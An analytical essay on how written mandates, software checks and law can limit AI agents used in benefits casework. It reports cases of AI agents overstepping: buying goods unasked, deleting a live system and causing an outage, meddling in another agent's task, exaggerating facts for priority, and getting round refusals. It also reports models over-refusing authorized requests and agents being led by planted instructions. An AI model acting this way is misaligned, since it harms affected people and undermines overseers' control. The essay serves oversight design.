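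Rates from real use look far lower than rates from tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, puts attempts to get around restrictions at under 0.01 per cent of completions. But the two kinds of rate measure different things, because test designers choose tempting situations, while a company's monitoring includes a lot of routine work and catches only what its monitors recognize. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task may need many. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 completions and each benefit file took 100 completions, about 1 file in 100 would involve such an attempt, assuming the attempts were independent. An agency with a million files would have about 10,000 such files.

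### Authority that accumulates across tasks

An overeager action, like any other error, becomes mandate creep when officials learn of it and let the agent keep doing it. Scope can also grow more slowly, when an agent keeps its access from one job to the next and nobody reconsiders whether it should.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overreach within a task from slower growth in a system's access or authority. It classifies 695 incidents from two public databases, many of which involved ordinary chatbots. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user had delegated in the current task. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Access or authority granted for one purpose extended to others over time in only 44 incidents. In one of these, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited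 an engineer's elevated access when it received a bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt part of a live system without the two-person approval such changes normally needed, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

Accumulated authority may not be rare, despite the gap between 261 and 44, because the databases record events that reached the news. A login left active six months too long doesn't make the news until something breaks. Even Kiro's case came to light because of the outage.

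An AI agent in a benefits office could exceed its scope without anyone noticing. Suppose it receives access to tax records for a two-week audit, and nobody remembers to remove that access. In March the agent uses the records to settle a doubtful claim, and the caseworker is pleased with the result. The agent saves a note that tax records are useful for such claims, and by summer it checks them for everyone. It never defies an instruction, and each use looks much like the last.

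None of the three benchmarks could detect this. AuthorizationBench stops each run after five minutes or 35 turns. Some of its tasks include an expired instruction or leftover information from an earlier session, but the researchers wrote that history, so the test cannot show how authority builds up. The continuation audits allow at most three exchanges after the cut, and the scenarios in Overeager-Bench are separate tasks.

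### Why the tests fit casework badly

All three benchmarks treat authorization as a matter between the agent and its user. But a caseworker cannot authorize what the law forbids, and the person harmed by overreach is usually the claimant, who never sees the agent. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refuses every out-of-scope action, but a fraud investigator whose agent has found €10,000 in bank records it had no right to open may well be pleased, and may ask for the same check on the next file. The studies count only actions that users did not want, so they miss illegal actions that users would welcome.

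A better test would give an agent several months of realistic case files, legal limits that appear in statutes rather than in the request, and a simulated supervisor who rewards it for recovering money. It would record whose data the agent opened, what happened to those people's payments, and whether the supervisor objected. It would also need to use current models, since they are replaced quickly. Overeager-Bench tested Sonnet 4.6, and AuthorizationBench used its successor later the same year.

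## What limits can a mandate state?

A written statement of scope can make AI agents overstep less often. The instruction "reduce improper payments" contains only a purpose. A *bounded mandate* also limits whom a system may affect, what it may do to them and for how long, in terms specific enough for an outsider to tell when the system has overstepped. Such a mandate can govern an AI agent, a fixed program or a team of caseworkers.

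### The parts of a bounded mandate

A mandate's purpose determines which results count as success. "Correct overpayments and underpayments of housing benefit" is better than "reduce improper payments", because it covers one programme and counts money the agency owes as well as money claimants owe. But a purpose does not specify the means, and people who want to expand a programme can cite its purpose to support almost anything, as the IMF's leaders did with the goals of employment and income.

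A mandate should also define the people it covers and the period under review, because both can expand without an amendment. A clause about "recipients" may come to include former recipients, or partners and landlords whose names appear in the same files. A clause that names a whole database can expand too, because the database's owner may add to it. Permission to use "employers' records" covers much more once employers report home addresses and working hours along with pay. Listing each item and its permitted uses is safer.

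A mandate should define the permitted actions with specific verbs such as "compare", "ask" and "propose". An agent with permission to "resolve" mismatches could send a letter, change a record or cancel a payment. The mandate should also require a particular kind of evidence before the agent takes any step that leaves someone worse off. This requirement offers little protection if officials can count a guess or a failure to reply as evidence.

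A mandate can also state the most severe consequence the system may impose. This limit should apply to the total for each person, since small consequences add up. If an office may withhold 10 per cent of a benefit for each debt, someone with four debts could lose 40 per cent.

A volume cap limits how much harm an undiscovered mistake can do. Suppose 2 per cent of an agency's letters are wrong and staff take eight weeks to find out. By then, 80 people have received a wrong letter if the agency sends 500 a week, compared with 3,200 if it sends 20,000. However, a cap doesn't make any single letter more accurate, and managers may start to treat it as a target. An end date makes someone decide whether the programme should continue, unless renewal is automatic. It also achieves less if staff switch off the software but leave its access to the data in place.

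Some cases should go to a person, such as those in which a claimant disputes the facts. This safeguard works only if that person has time to read the file and the power to reject the software's recommendation.

The mandate should name who may amend it and define changes to settings as amendments. Otherwise, a technician could halve the threshold for a "mismatch" and bring thousands more people within its scope without changing the text. The mandate should also set a default for actions it does not list.

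### Goals, rules and standards

Drafters can write most of these limits in three ways. To prevent false debts, they could set a goal ("keep false debts to a minimum"), a rule ("raise no debt without a payslip for every fortnight") or a standard ("raise no debt without reasonable evidence"). With the goal, whoever runs the system can still accept some false debts for the sake of other aims. The rule defines in advance what counts as enough evidence, while the standard leaves someone to decide that case by case.

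The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make more sense for situations that come up often. Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to work out and almost nothing to apply, while applying a standard takes $40 of an officer's time per case. The rule pays for itself after 5,000 cases, which a large benefits office could reach in days.

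AI agents seem to change this calculation, since an agent can judge what is "reasonable" in each file at very little cost. But then the model decides what the standard means. Caseworkers make different mistakes, which their colleagues may notice, whereas a model may make the same mistake in every file. Standards are also easy to stretch. An Australian government lawyer thought officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but officials could treat every unanswered letter as meeting that condition.

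Clear rules can do harm too. The Dutch tax authority treated debts above €3,000 as showing intent or gross negligence, without asking what parents had intended. Rules are better for limiting harsh treatment and standards are better for allowing leniency, so an office might forbid raising a debt without payslips but let an officer waive a debt if repayment would cause unreasonable hardship. That discretion only matters if someone exercises it. When Australia's Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in its penalties for job seekers, it turned a rule into something closer to a standard, but the software kept applying the old rule.

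### What to do about unlisted actions

No drafter can list everything a system might do, because new tools make new actions possible and harmless actions can do harm in combination. Adding more detail can also block legitimate actions. If a mandate accepts only employers' pay records as evidence, the agency can't correct an underpayment to a self-employed claimant. Requiring approval for more cases leaves approvers less time for each one. If an officer has 420 minutes a day for the difficult cases among 1,000 files, a mandate that refers 2 per cent of the files allows 21 minutes for each, and one that refers 20 per cent allows about two.

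The default, which is the rule for actions the mandate doesn't list, matters more than any other single clause because it covers everything the drafters didn't think of. Suppose an agent can take 200 kinds of action, and the drafters permit 40, forbid 20, and don't consider the other 140. The agent may take 180 kinds of action if the default allows unlisted actions, but only 40 if it forbids them.

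Forbidding unlisted actions also makes drafting mistakes easier to find, because an officer will soon complain if the agent can't do something useful that the drafters forgot to permit. If a mandate instead allows everything it doesn't forbid, a claimant may be the first to suffer from a harmful action the drafters overlooked, and may never learn that an agent was involved.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. An agent that sets aside an unusual claim may leave a family without money, much as the Dutch benefits office delayed payments while officials checked files. The default therefore has to cover payment during the wait. The agency can keep paying existing recipients while an officer looks at the case. It could make a provisional payment to new claimants after a fixed number of days, although this would let through some false claims.

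### How AI developers define scope

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, required a model working on a complex task to stay within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user (OpenAI, 2025). The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects, such as spending money or using data, are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. It must also include a time limit, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

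The model may not leave the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider one. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same scope. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that the model keeps asking about trivial actions, because users may get into the habit of approving everything.

OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, limits on particular tools and any additional details. The form suits someone booking a trip with their own money. A benefits office would have to put its most important limits under "additional details", because the form has no fields for the people affected, the evidence required or the most severe consequence allowed. The original user can also approve a wider scope, which a caseworker may have no right to do. But developers' instructions outrank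 users' in the *Model Spec*, so an agency that builds its own system could put the mandate in the developer instructions, where caseworkers couldn't override it.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One reason, given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, with a few changes that affect scope. The new version forbids models from getting round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. But it lets users explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which neither users nor developers could override before. Mowshowitz regrets that change, but notes an AI model's opinion that it makes no functional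 difference.

The new version also covers how models use memory and context. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* ("OpenAI's Model Spec now regulates remembering") that a model should not use information merely because it is available, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An agent that checked tax records for one doubtful claim and then began checking them for everyone would violate both principles. In another example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. A benefits office could likewise send cases to a person when circumstances have changed, as well as when the sum is large. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

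OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity is very broad, but the 2025 version of its Model Spec prohibited models from taking actions aimed directly at that goal unless explicitly instructed to. A public agency could similarly make its managers responsible to the legislature for reducing improper payments and give the software only narrower tasks.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly describes the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have, and adds only a short list of absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to stay within what people have asked for and authorized, as a conscientious professional would, and Claude has to work out what that standard requires in each case. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so any other instruction or training should be consistent with its letter and spirit. But no developer's document can specify the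 limits of a particular benefit, so an agency that uses Claude still has to write its own mandate.

A mandate may also have to cover agents that act without waiting for a request. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes assistants that work continuously under a mandate that their user can revoke. Such an agent would decide whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or deliberately do nothing. Ferreira warns that without an explicit mandate, its constant presence could drift towards intrusion or surveillance. Ferreira also distinguishes the person who holds the mandate from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Under this division, a contractor running an agent for a ministry could switch it off but not widen its task. The paper is theoretical and gives no evidence that agents would respect the division.

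Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that agents working together can develop shared commitments beyond the tasks their users assigned, including a commitment to keep the group itself going. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks developers should train agents to leave authority over such arrangements with their users, even when another agent tries to redirect them. Suppose a benefits office's agent and a tax office's agent start exchanging records every night because it is efficient. Each may have permission for a single exchange, but no official has approved the nightly commitment. A mandate can require a named person's consent before agents make standing arrangements of this kind.

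### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses a system's *intended purpose* to help determine which rules apply to it. This is the use intended by the provider, usually the company that developed the system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's sales material counts as well as its instructions and technical documents, so a company can't avoid rules by describing a narrow use in the manual and advertising a wider one.

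The idea is useful to drafters because it defines a system by its use, which can change while the software stays the same. Comparing the stated purpose of the Dutch risk scores with their later role in inquiries into terrorist financing would have shown that their use had changed, even though the model had not.

The weakness is that the provider writes the purpose and may prefer a broad one. A purpose such as "supporting benefit administration" would cover almost anything an agency later wanted to do. The provider also cannot grant public authority, so an agency may need a much narrower mandate than the provider's stated purpose.

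### A bounded version of "reduce improper payments"

A hypothetical housing benefit office could give its software the following mandate. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. Purpose: find and correct overpayments and underpayments of housing benefit.
2. People: check current recipients only, and only payments from the past 12 months.
3. Data: use their claims, the payslips they supply and employers' reports of each payday. Do not use nationality, medical records or bank records.
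4. Actions: compare records, ask recipients to explain a mismatch and propose corrections to an officer, who decides. Make no standing arrangements with other systems.
5. Evidence: propose a debt only with direct evidence of the person's actual income in each week concerned. An average, a risk score or a failure to reply is not evidence.
6. Heaviest consequence: repayment of the amount overpaid, at no more than 5 per cent of the person's benefit in total. Do not suspend payments, add penalties or label anyone a fraudster.
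7. Volume: send at most 500 letters a week, or fewer if officers cannot read every reply within ten working days.
8. End date: stop after 12 months, when access to the data also ends.
9. Cases for a person: pass on any dispute, any sign of hardship, any suspected fraud and any debt above $1,000.
10. Amendments: only the minister may widen these limits, within existing law and after publishing the change. Changes to settings count.
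11. Unlisted actions: do not take them. Keep paying the benefit and ask an officer.

Under this mandate, the office would miss some real overpayments. For example, employers' reports don't reveal cash-in-hand work, and the office could not look for it in bank records. If ministers found this unacceptable, they could add bank records to the mandate for a defined group of cases, but they would have to do so openly.

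### Testing the mandate on Robodebt and the Dutch checks

The evidence clause rules out Robodebt's averaged debts, because neither an average nor a failure to reply counts as evidence. Under this clause, the woman in the earlier example would not have received a false debt of A$5,850.

The volume cap alone would not have protected her. At 500 letters a week, working through the first 866,857 discrepancies would have taken about 33 years, but her letter could have gone out in the first week. That pace would also have put the savings target out of reach, giving officials a strong reason to seek an amendment.

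No clause in the mandate would have stopped an official from misleading another department, or made officials act on the critical legal advice they left in draft. They might have ignored the mandate as they ignored the Social Security Act, which already required evidence about each fortnight. The mandate would have helped mainly by making the deception harder. Officials won Cabinet's approval by leaving averaging out of the proposal. If Cabinet had approved an evidence clause, officials would have had to ask for its removal or breach it, and an auditor can find a breach more easily than an omission from a proposal.

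In the Dutch case, the data clause forbids the use of nationality, so it rules out the benefits office's search for every Ghanaian applicant. However, the mandate also refers suspected fraud to a human investigator, who could have run the same search in another system. Investigators would need a mandate with similar limits.

The all-or-nothing repayment rule is harder to stop. The consequence clause, which limits repayment to "the amount overpaid", would not have protected the family that paid €80 too little towards childcare, because officials believed that such a family had no right to any benefit and had therefore been overpaid the full €11,520. Drafters could instead have limited repayments in proportion to the mistake, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court read the law as forbidding this, and no clause written by the office or its minister could have overridden that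 reading. The minister could at most have kept such cases away from the software while asking Parliament to change the act.

### Does a tight mandate only move discretion elsewhere?

Sceptics are right that a tight mandate does not remove discretion, because whoever writes the limits still has a lot of power. A drafter who chooses between requiring "a payslip" and "reasonable evidence" may affect more claimants than any caseworker does, and anyone who can later amend that clause has the same power.

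Stating a limit in the mandate moves discretion to the drafter, whose choices others can question. The drafter usually decides before knowing who will bear the consequences, and makes a single decision that legislators, courts and claimants can all read. The same choice is much harder to challenge if it is spread across software settings or an agent's decisions in thousands of files.

Making a mandate hard to amend can protect its limits, but it also hinders useful revisions. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, attributes the power of the U.S. Constitution partly to the difficulty of amending it, but thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make its own constitution hard to change, because circumstances will change and people will learn more. A benefits mandate will need revision for the same reasons. Drafters can ease this conflict by making limits easier to tighten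 than to loosen. For instance, any senior officer could stop the software from proposing debts, while only the minister could let it propose more.

The limits stated in a mandate do not restrain a minister or legislature that knowingly uses its authority to widen a programme, though such a decision is not mandate creep.

Gradual amendment is a greater danger, because each change may look too small to debate. If a minister raises the weekly cap of 500 letters by 20 per cent every three months, the cap will be about 2,150 after two years. Each notice of an amendment should therefore show the original limit next to the proposed one, so that readers can see the total increase as well as the latest one.

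## Which limits can software enforce?

A written mandate restrains an AI agent only if something stops the agent when it oversteps. Software can do this when it can check a limit against recorded facts as the agent acts. A program can look up which data an agent wants to open, what type of action it proposes, who would receive a letter, how many letters the office has sent this week and whether the mandate has ended. Software can therefore check most limits on people, data, actions, volume and time automatically.

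Software mostly cannot enforce limits that depend on purpose, proportionality or the adequacy of evidence. A log can show that an agent opened a payslip but not why, and no database field records whether recovering $150 is fair to someone who is behind on the rent. Officials can replace such a limit with a test that a program can run, such as "the file contains a payslip for every week of the debt". The program can then confirm that the payslips are there, but not that they are genuine. A bad test gives false confidence, because a case can pass it and still be wrong. Robodebt's software could have confirmed that the tax office had an income figure for every person the scheme pursued, and the debts would have been just as wrong.

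### One claimant's case, step by step

Suppose the housing benefit office with the sample mandate asks an agent to compare recipients' declared earnings for March with their employers' reports. One recipient, Ana, declared $600, but her employer reported $900. Several mechanisms can control what the agent does about the difference.

*Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which person or amount the request names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Here, the agent would have a tool for reading earnings but none for reading bank records, and a query about Ana would return only her March pay.

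It is hard to limit an agent's access to what its task requires because organizations grant permissions by role but assign work by task, as *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) points out. They don't change a login's permissions for each task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes deriving a short-lived certificate from each request, which can narrow the login's standing permissions but never widen them. If the request were to compare March earnings, the system would hide the tool for exporting records in bulk, even if the login could normally use it.

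*Purpose-based access control* attaches permitted purposes to data. If Ana's pay report is labelled "benefit calculation", the software refuses a request made for "fraud investigation". But it checks only the declared purpose, so an agent that declares "benefit calculation" gets the report even if it then uses it to investigate fraud. Having the office's case system set the purpose when it assigns the task is safer than letting the agent declare one.

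Under a *volume cap* of 500 letters a week, the software counts the letters it sends and holds any after the 500th. The letter to Ana goes out if it is the 312th. A rate limit does the same over a shorter period, such as 20 letters an hour, which gives staff more time to notice a fault.

A *runtime policy check* is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a letter asking Ana about the $300, the program holds the proposal and collects the relevant facts: Ana is a current recipient, March falls within the past 12 months, and the letter asks a question without demanding money. It compares these facts with the rules, then allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. *Agentao* (2026) describes one such system with these three outcomes. Another, *ActGov* (2026), uses a language model only to extract facts, such as where a figure came from, and decides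 by fixed rules, which makes it harder for misleading text in a file to influence the result.

Ana replies that she forgot an extra shift and sends her payslips. The agent calculates that the office overpaid her by $150 and proposes recovering it. The proposal needs an *approval step*, in which an officer reviews it and the payslips, then decides. The software should tie the approval to the exact action, so that a change from $150 to $1,500 requires a new decision.

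If the agent uses a second agent to read the scanned payslips, it can give that agent an *expiring credential*, a digital key that opens only those documents and stops working when the job is done. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a system that withdraws such keys as soon as a subtask ends. This would stop an agent from keeping access to tax records after a two-week audit, but it would not erase what the agent had already copied. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a stored result can outlast access to its source.

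Finally, a *tamper-evident log* records each step. Every entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone deletes the entry showing that the agent opened Ana's medical file, the codes that follow no longer match. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate them all, so another organization should hold copies of recent codes. A log doesn't prevent any action, and its entries can be false from the start, but others can use it to reconstruct what happened. Kanchi used such logs to replay test runs and count violations without relying on a model's judgment.

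### How much overreach do automatic checks prevent?

Kanchi tested two agents in a simulated security team's queue. Their instructions assigned them one incident each, but each could technically alter the other's. Without a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. A rule against touching the other incident reduced all three counts to zero. This result was guaranteed because the rule blocked exactly the actions that Kanchi was counting.

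With the rule in place, both agents finished in all 40 runs, up from 16 with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek. Interference had caused many of the failures, so preventing it did not reduce useful work. But Kanchi had designed the test to encourage interference by rewarding agents for outperforming each other. Two newer Claude models never interfered in 100 runs of related tests.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a check against malicious instructions planted in the material an agent read. The check cut the number of runs with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. A second model gave similar results, though both models were small by 2026 standards. When the check received only part of the record of the agent's actions and blocked whatever it could not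 assess, the agent completed only 77 per cent of harmless tasks. An office with incomplete records could therefore lose much more work than the drop from 104 to 100 suggests.

In Zhu and Wang's trials on 34 invented tasks, no unsafe action took effect under their certificates. However, the system accepted some overbroad actions as drafts, at a rate of 9 to 27 per cent, so a person would still have had to catch them. A stricter check removed these drafts but also substantially reduced useful work.

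Other results are mixed:

- *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared 24 pairs of runs with and without a block on an unauthorized side action. Blocking it improved the task result in 12 pairs and made none worse.
- *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple rules could raise task success by stopping an agent from corrupting a database in ways it could not repair.
- *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar rules on a set of customer service tasks and found no significant effect.

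A rule can improve results only if the agent would otherwise break it, so these findings are compatible.

Much of this research concerns attackers rather than an agent's own overreach on a harmless task. *AgentBound* (2025), an early system for restricting agents' tools, blocked a broad range of known attacks with a negligible slowdown. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that none of the access-control papers it reviewed dealt with such overreach.

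Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reviews many of the company's coding agent's actions before they take effect. This reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up" some work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history.

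Even a low rate of wrongful blocks matters when overreach is rare. Suppose an agency's agents take a million actions and 1 in 1,000 is overeager. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would stop 830 of the 1,000 overeager actions along with about 4,000 legitimate ones, so about five blocks in six would be mistakes. Anthropic says a wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, but in casework it could also delay someone's payment.

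Model-based checkers work better with explicit rules. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), one checker's accuracy fell from 100 to 75 per cent when researchers removed its written rules, though they used only 20 scenarios.

Checks also cannot make an agent do work that it wrongly refuses. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 135 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differed only in one fact, such as who had written a document or what the user had permission to do, and the agent should have carried out one and refused the other. Models handled both correctly in 5.8 per cent of pairs without that fact, and in 49 per cent with full information about sources and permissions. Blocking every unauthorized action would have raised the latter figure only to 63 per cent, because the models failed to carry out 37 per cent of the authorized requests. The most common reason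 they gave was that the material was sensitive.

### Do people read what they approve?

In Qu and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped far less when their framework asked for permission first, but asking helps only if someone considers the request. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

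The same article describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment. A benefits officer who has to answer for mistakes might be more careful, but might also face hundreds of requests a day.

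Some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving more than growing trust. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent carried on by another route.

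People may also approve an unauthorized action because they like it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant that attempted seven actions outside its task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, while those who wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 40 per cent. The rule writers blocked less because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. They had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorized actions that went ahead in their group. Both groups let the assistant finish most of its required work.

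Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, 12 let the assistant read bank transactions that its task did not require. The benefits office's mandate bans the use of bank records, so the software there should refuse such a request without offering the officer an "approve" button.

Clearer approval requests help people reject unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. With a conventional request, volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. When they could also see the exact details, the original restriction and a list of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 33 per cent. A screen that summarized the combined effect of those steps reduced this to 24 per cent, though the last improvement could be due to chance. Volunteers using that screen also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions (86 per cent, down from 92)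 and took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as with a conventional request. At that speed, one officer could review 500 letters in under five hours, but Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week would have taken about 184 hours.

Asking people for approval less often may also make them more attentive. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, though a plan may contain more to disagree with. An office could let software decide the clear cases and send officers only the ones that require judgment.

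### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

Income averaging could arise in the same way. An agent in Ana's office might have permission to read employers' reports, do arithmetic and propose a debt. If an employer reports only an annual total, and the agent divides it by 52 and uses the result to propose a debt, it has used an average as evidence, which the mandate forbids.

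Software can catch this if it tracks where information comes from. It could label the annual total and everything calculated from it, then refuse any debt proposal that relies on a labelled figure. The check by Hossain and colleagues tracks files in a similar way. It detected 86 per cent of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20 per cent when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. With tracking, software can partly check whether evidence is adequate, as long as someone has worked out in advance which sources are inadequate.

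Some violations can be detected only by comparing cases. Suppose the agent needs Ana's name to address a letter, but must not let a foreign-sounding name affect whom it asks for extra documents. Its request to Ana may look reasonable on its own. It breaks the rule only if the agent would not have asked someone with the same figures and a different name.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a checker can't detect any of these violations if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The rule concerns a difference between two runs, so each run on its own is consistent with it, and flagging either one would be a false alarm. In their tests, nine language models almost always approved the agent's actions when reviewing them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

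An office can apply this by giving the agent pairs of invented files that differ only in the claimant's name. It would need many pairs, because an agent's answers vary by chance. The office would learn how the agent tends to behave, but not whether Ana's letter was fair.

An agent can also do harm by misreporting facts within its own task. In Kanchi's tests, agents sometimes exaggerated the severity of their own incident to get priority, and the rule against touching the other incident could not prevent this. An agent in the benefits office might wrongly record that Ana had not replied, and every later check that relied on this entry would give the wrong answer. Checks should therefore take facts from the original records where possible.

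### Authority passed to other agents

Anthropic explains in its account of building auto mode that when an agent gives work to a helper agent, the agent's instructions replace the user's request, so the helper's task looks fully authorized. Auto mode's reviewer therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still distinguish what the agent chose from what the user requested. It checks again, this time looking at the helper's actions, before the results come back.

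In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose that an agent should be able to pass on no more authority than it has. They prove that no chain of helpers can then exceed the original authority, as long as every action goes through a check that applies the original limits. In practice, restrictions can get lost between systems. Permission to "ask Ana about March" might become "may send letters" in one system and "has a valid login" in the next. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured their design in a working system.

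Separate limits for each agent also do not enforce a limit on the whole task. If two helpers may each send 500 letters a week, the office could send 1,000. They need a shared counter that reserves a slot for each letter before it goes out, so that they cannot both claim the last one. Helpers can also keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so cancelling a task should cancel every credential issued for it.

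### Rules that the agency can change

These mechanisms enforce whatever rules someone gives them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that every enforcement mechanism it reviewed relies on the rule-writer being honest. Wei and Xiong's proofs likewise assume that an attacker does not control the service that grants permissions. In an agency, the managers who want to widen a programme may control that service, and the software would enforce their new rules just as it enforced the old ones.

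Users can also loosen rules without any deception. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's agent had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. These rules save clicks, and a benefits office with a backlog would be tempted to write them too.

People who write rules in good faith also make mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a test of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands, in which 69 to 99 per cent had gaps, depending on the type. This is another reason to forbid any action that isn't explicitly allowed.

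Software can make it harder to loosen the rules. It can require signatures from two departments, delay any change that widens the AI agent's powers, and send a record of each change to an outside auditor. But an agency that runs the servers can replace the software, so these safeguards depend on someone outside the agency who can see the change and object to it.

### Limits, mechanisms and remaining gaps

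| Limit | Can software check it? | Main mechanisms | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accessed | Yes | Least privilege, purpose labels | Copies can outlast access |
| Action and recipient | Yes | Rules before each tool call | Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result |
| Volume | Yes | A counter shared by all agents | Any single letter can still be wrong |
| Time | Yes | Expiring credentials | Helpers may continue if their credentials remain valid |
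| Purpose | Only the declared purpose | Purpose labels, tests with paired files | One case may not reveal the real reason for an action |
| Adequacy of evidence | Partly | Required documents, tracking of sources | Documents may be false, and rules may accept poor evidence |
| Proportionality | Mostly not | Fixed ceilings, approval by an officer | Officers may approve out of habit |
| Changes to the rules | It can record them | Two signatures, tamper-evident logs | The agency can replace the software |

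## Which limits can law and oversight bodies enforce?

Legal limits can restrain the managers who control an AI system's rules as well as the AI agents that follow them, because an agency can rewrite its own software but cannot overrule a court or change the law by itself. For these limits to work, somebody has to find out what the system is doing and take the matter to a body with the power to stop it.

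### Acting beyond legal power

In *ultra vires* review, a court compares what a public body did with what the law allowed it to do. A person affected by the action can usually bring the case, and the court can declare the action invalid. Amato's case ended Robodebt's averaging this way, without anyone having to prove that officials had lied.

This kind of review works best when the law is specific. If the Social Security Act had let officials raise a debt on whatever evidence they thought sufficient, Amato would have had a much weaker case.

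A related rule requires officials to consider the particular case when the law says they "may" do something. Software that always gives the same answer stops them from doing so, which lawyers call *fettering* their discretion. This happened in Australia when software kept cancelling job seekers' payments after Parliament had changed "must" to "may".

Courts have also had to decide whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In 2018 Australia's Full Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to excuse a taxpayer, Pintarich, from paying interest. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had reached that conclusion in their own mind. The letter therefore did not bind the tax office, though the same reasoning might help someone contest an automated debt.

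### How much can a legislature delegate?

Since 1928, the US Supreme Court has also required Congress to provide an *intelligible principle* when delegating power to an agency, which the agency must then follow. Someone harmed by the agency's action can argue in court that the law contains no such principle.

The Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecom companies to subsidize phone and internet services, without stating a maximum. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It held that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. It also held that "sufficient" set an upper limit as well as a lower one, because the agency could not raise more than the subsidies needed. The Court allowed a private company to calculate the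 contributions because the Commission kept the final decision.

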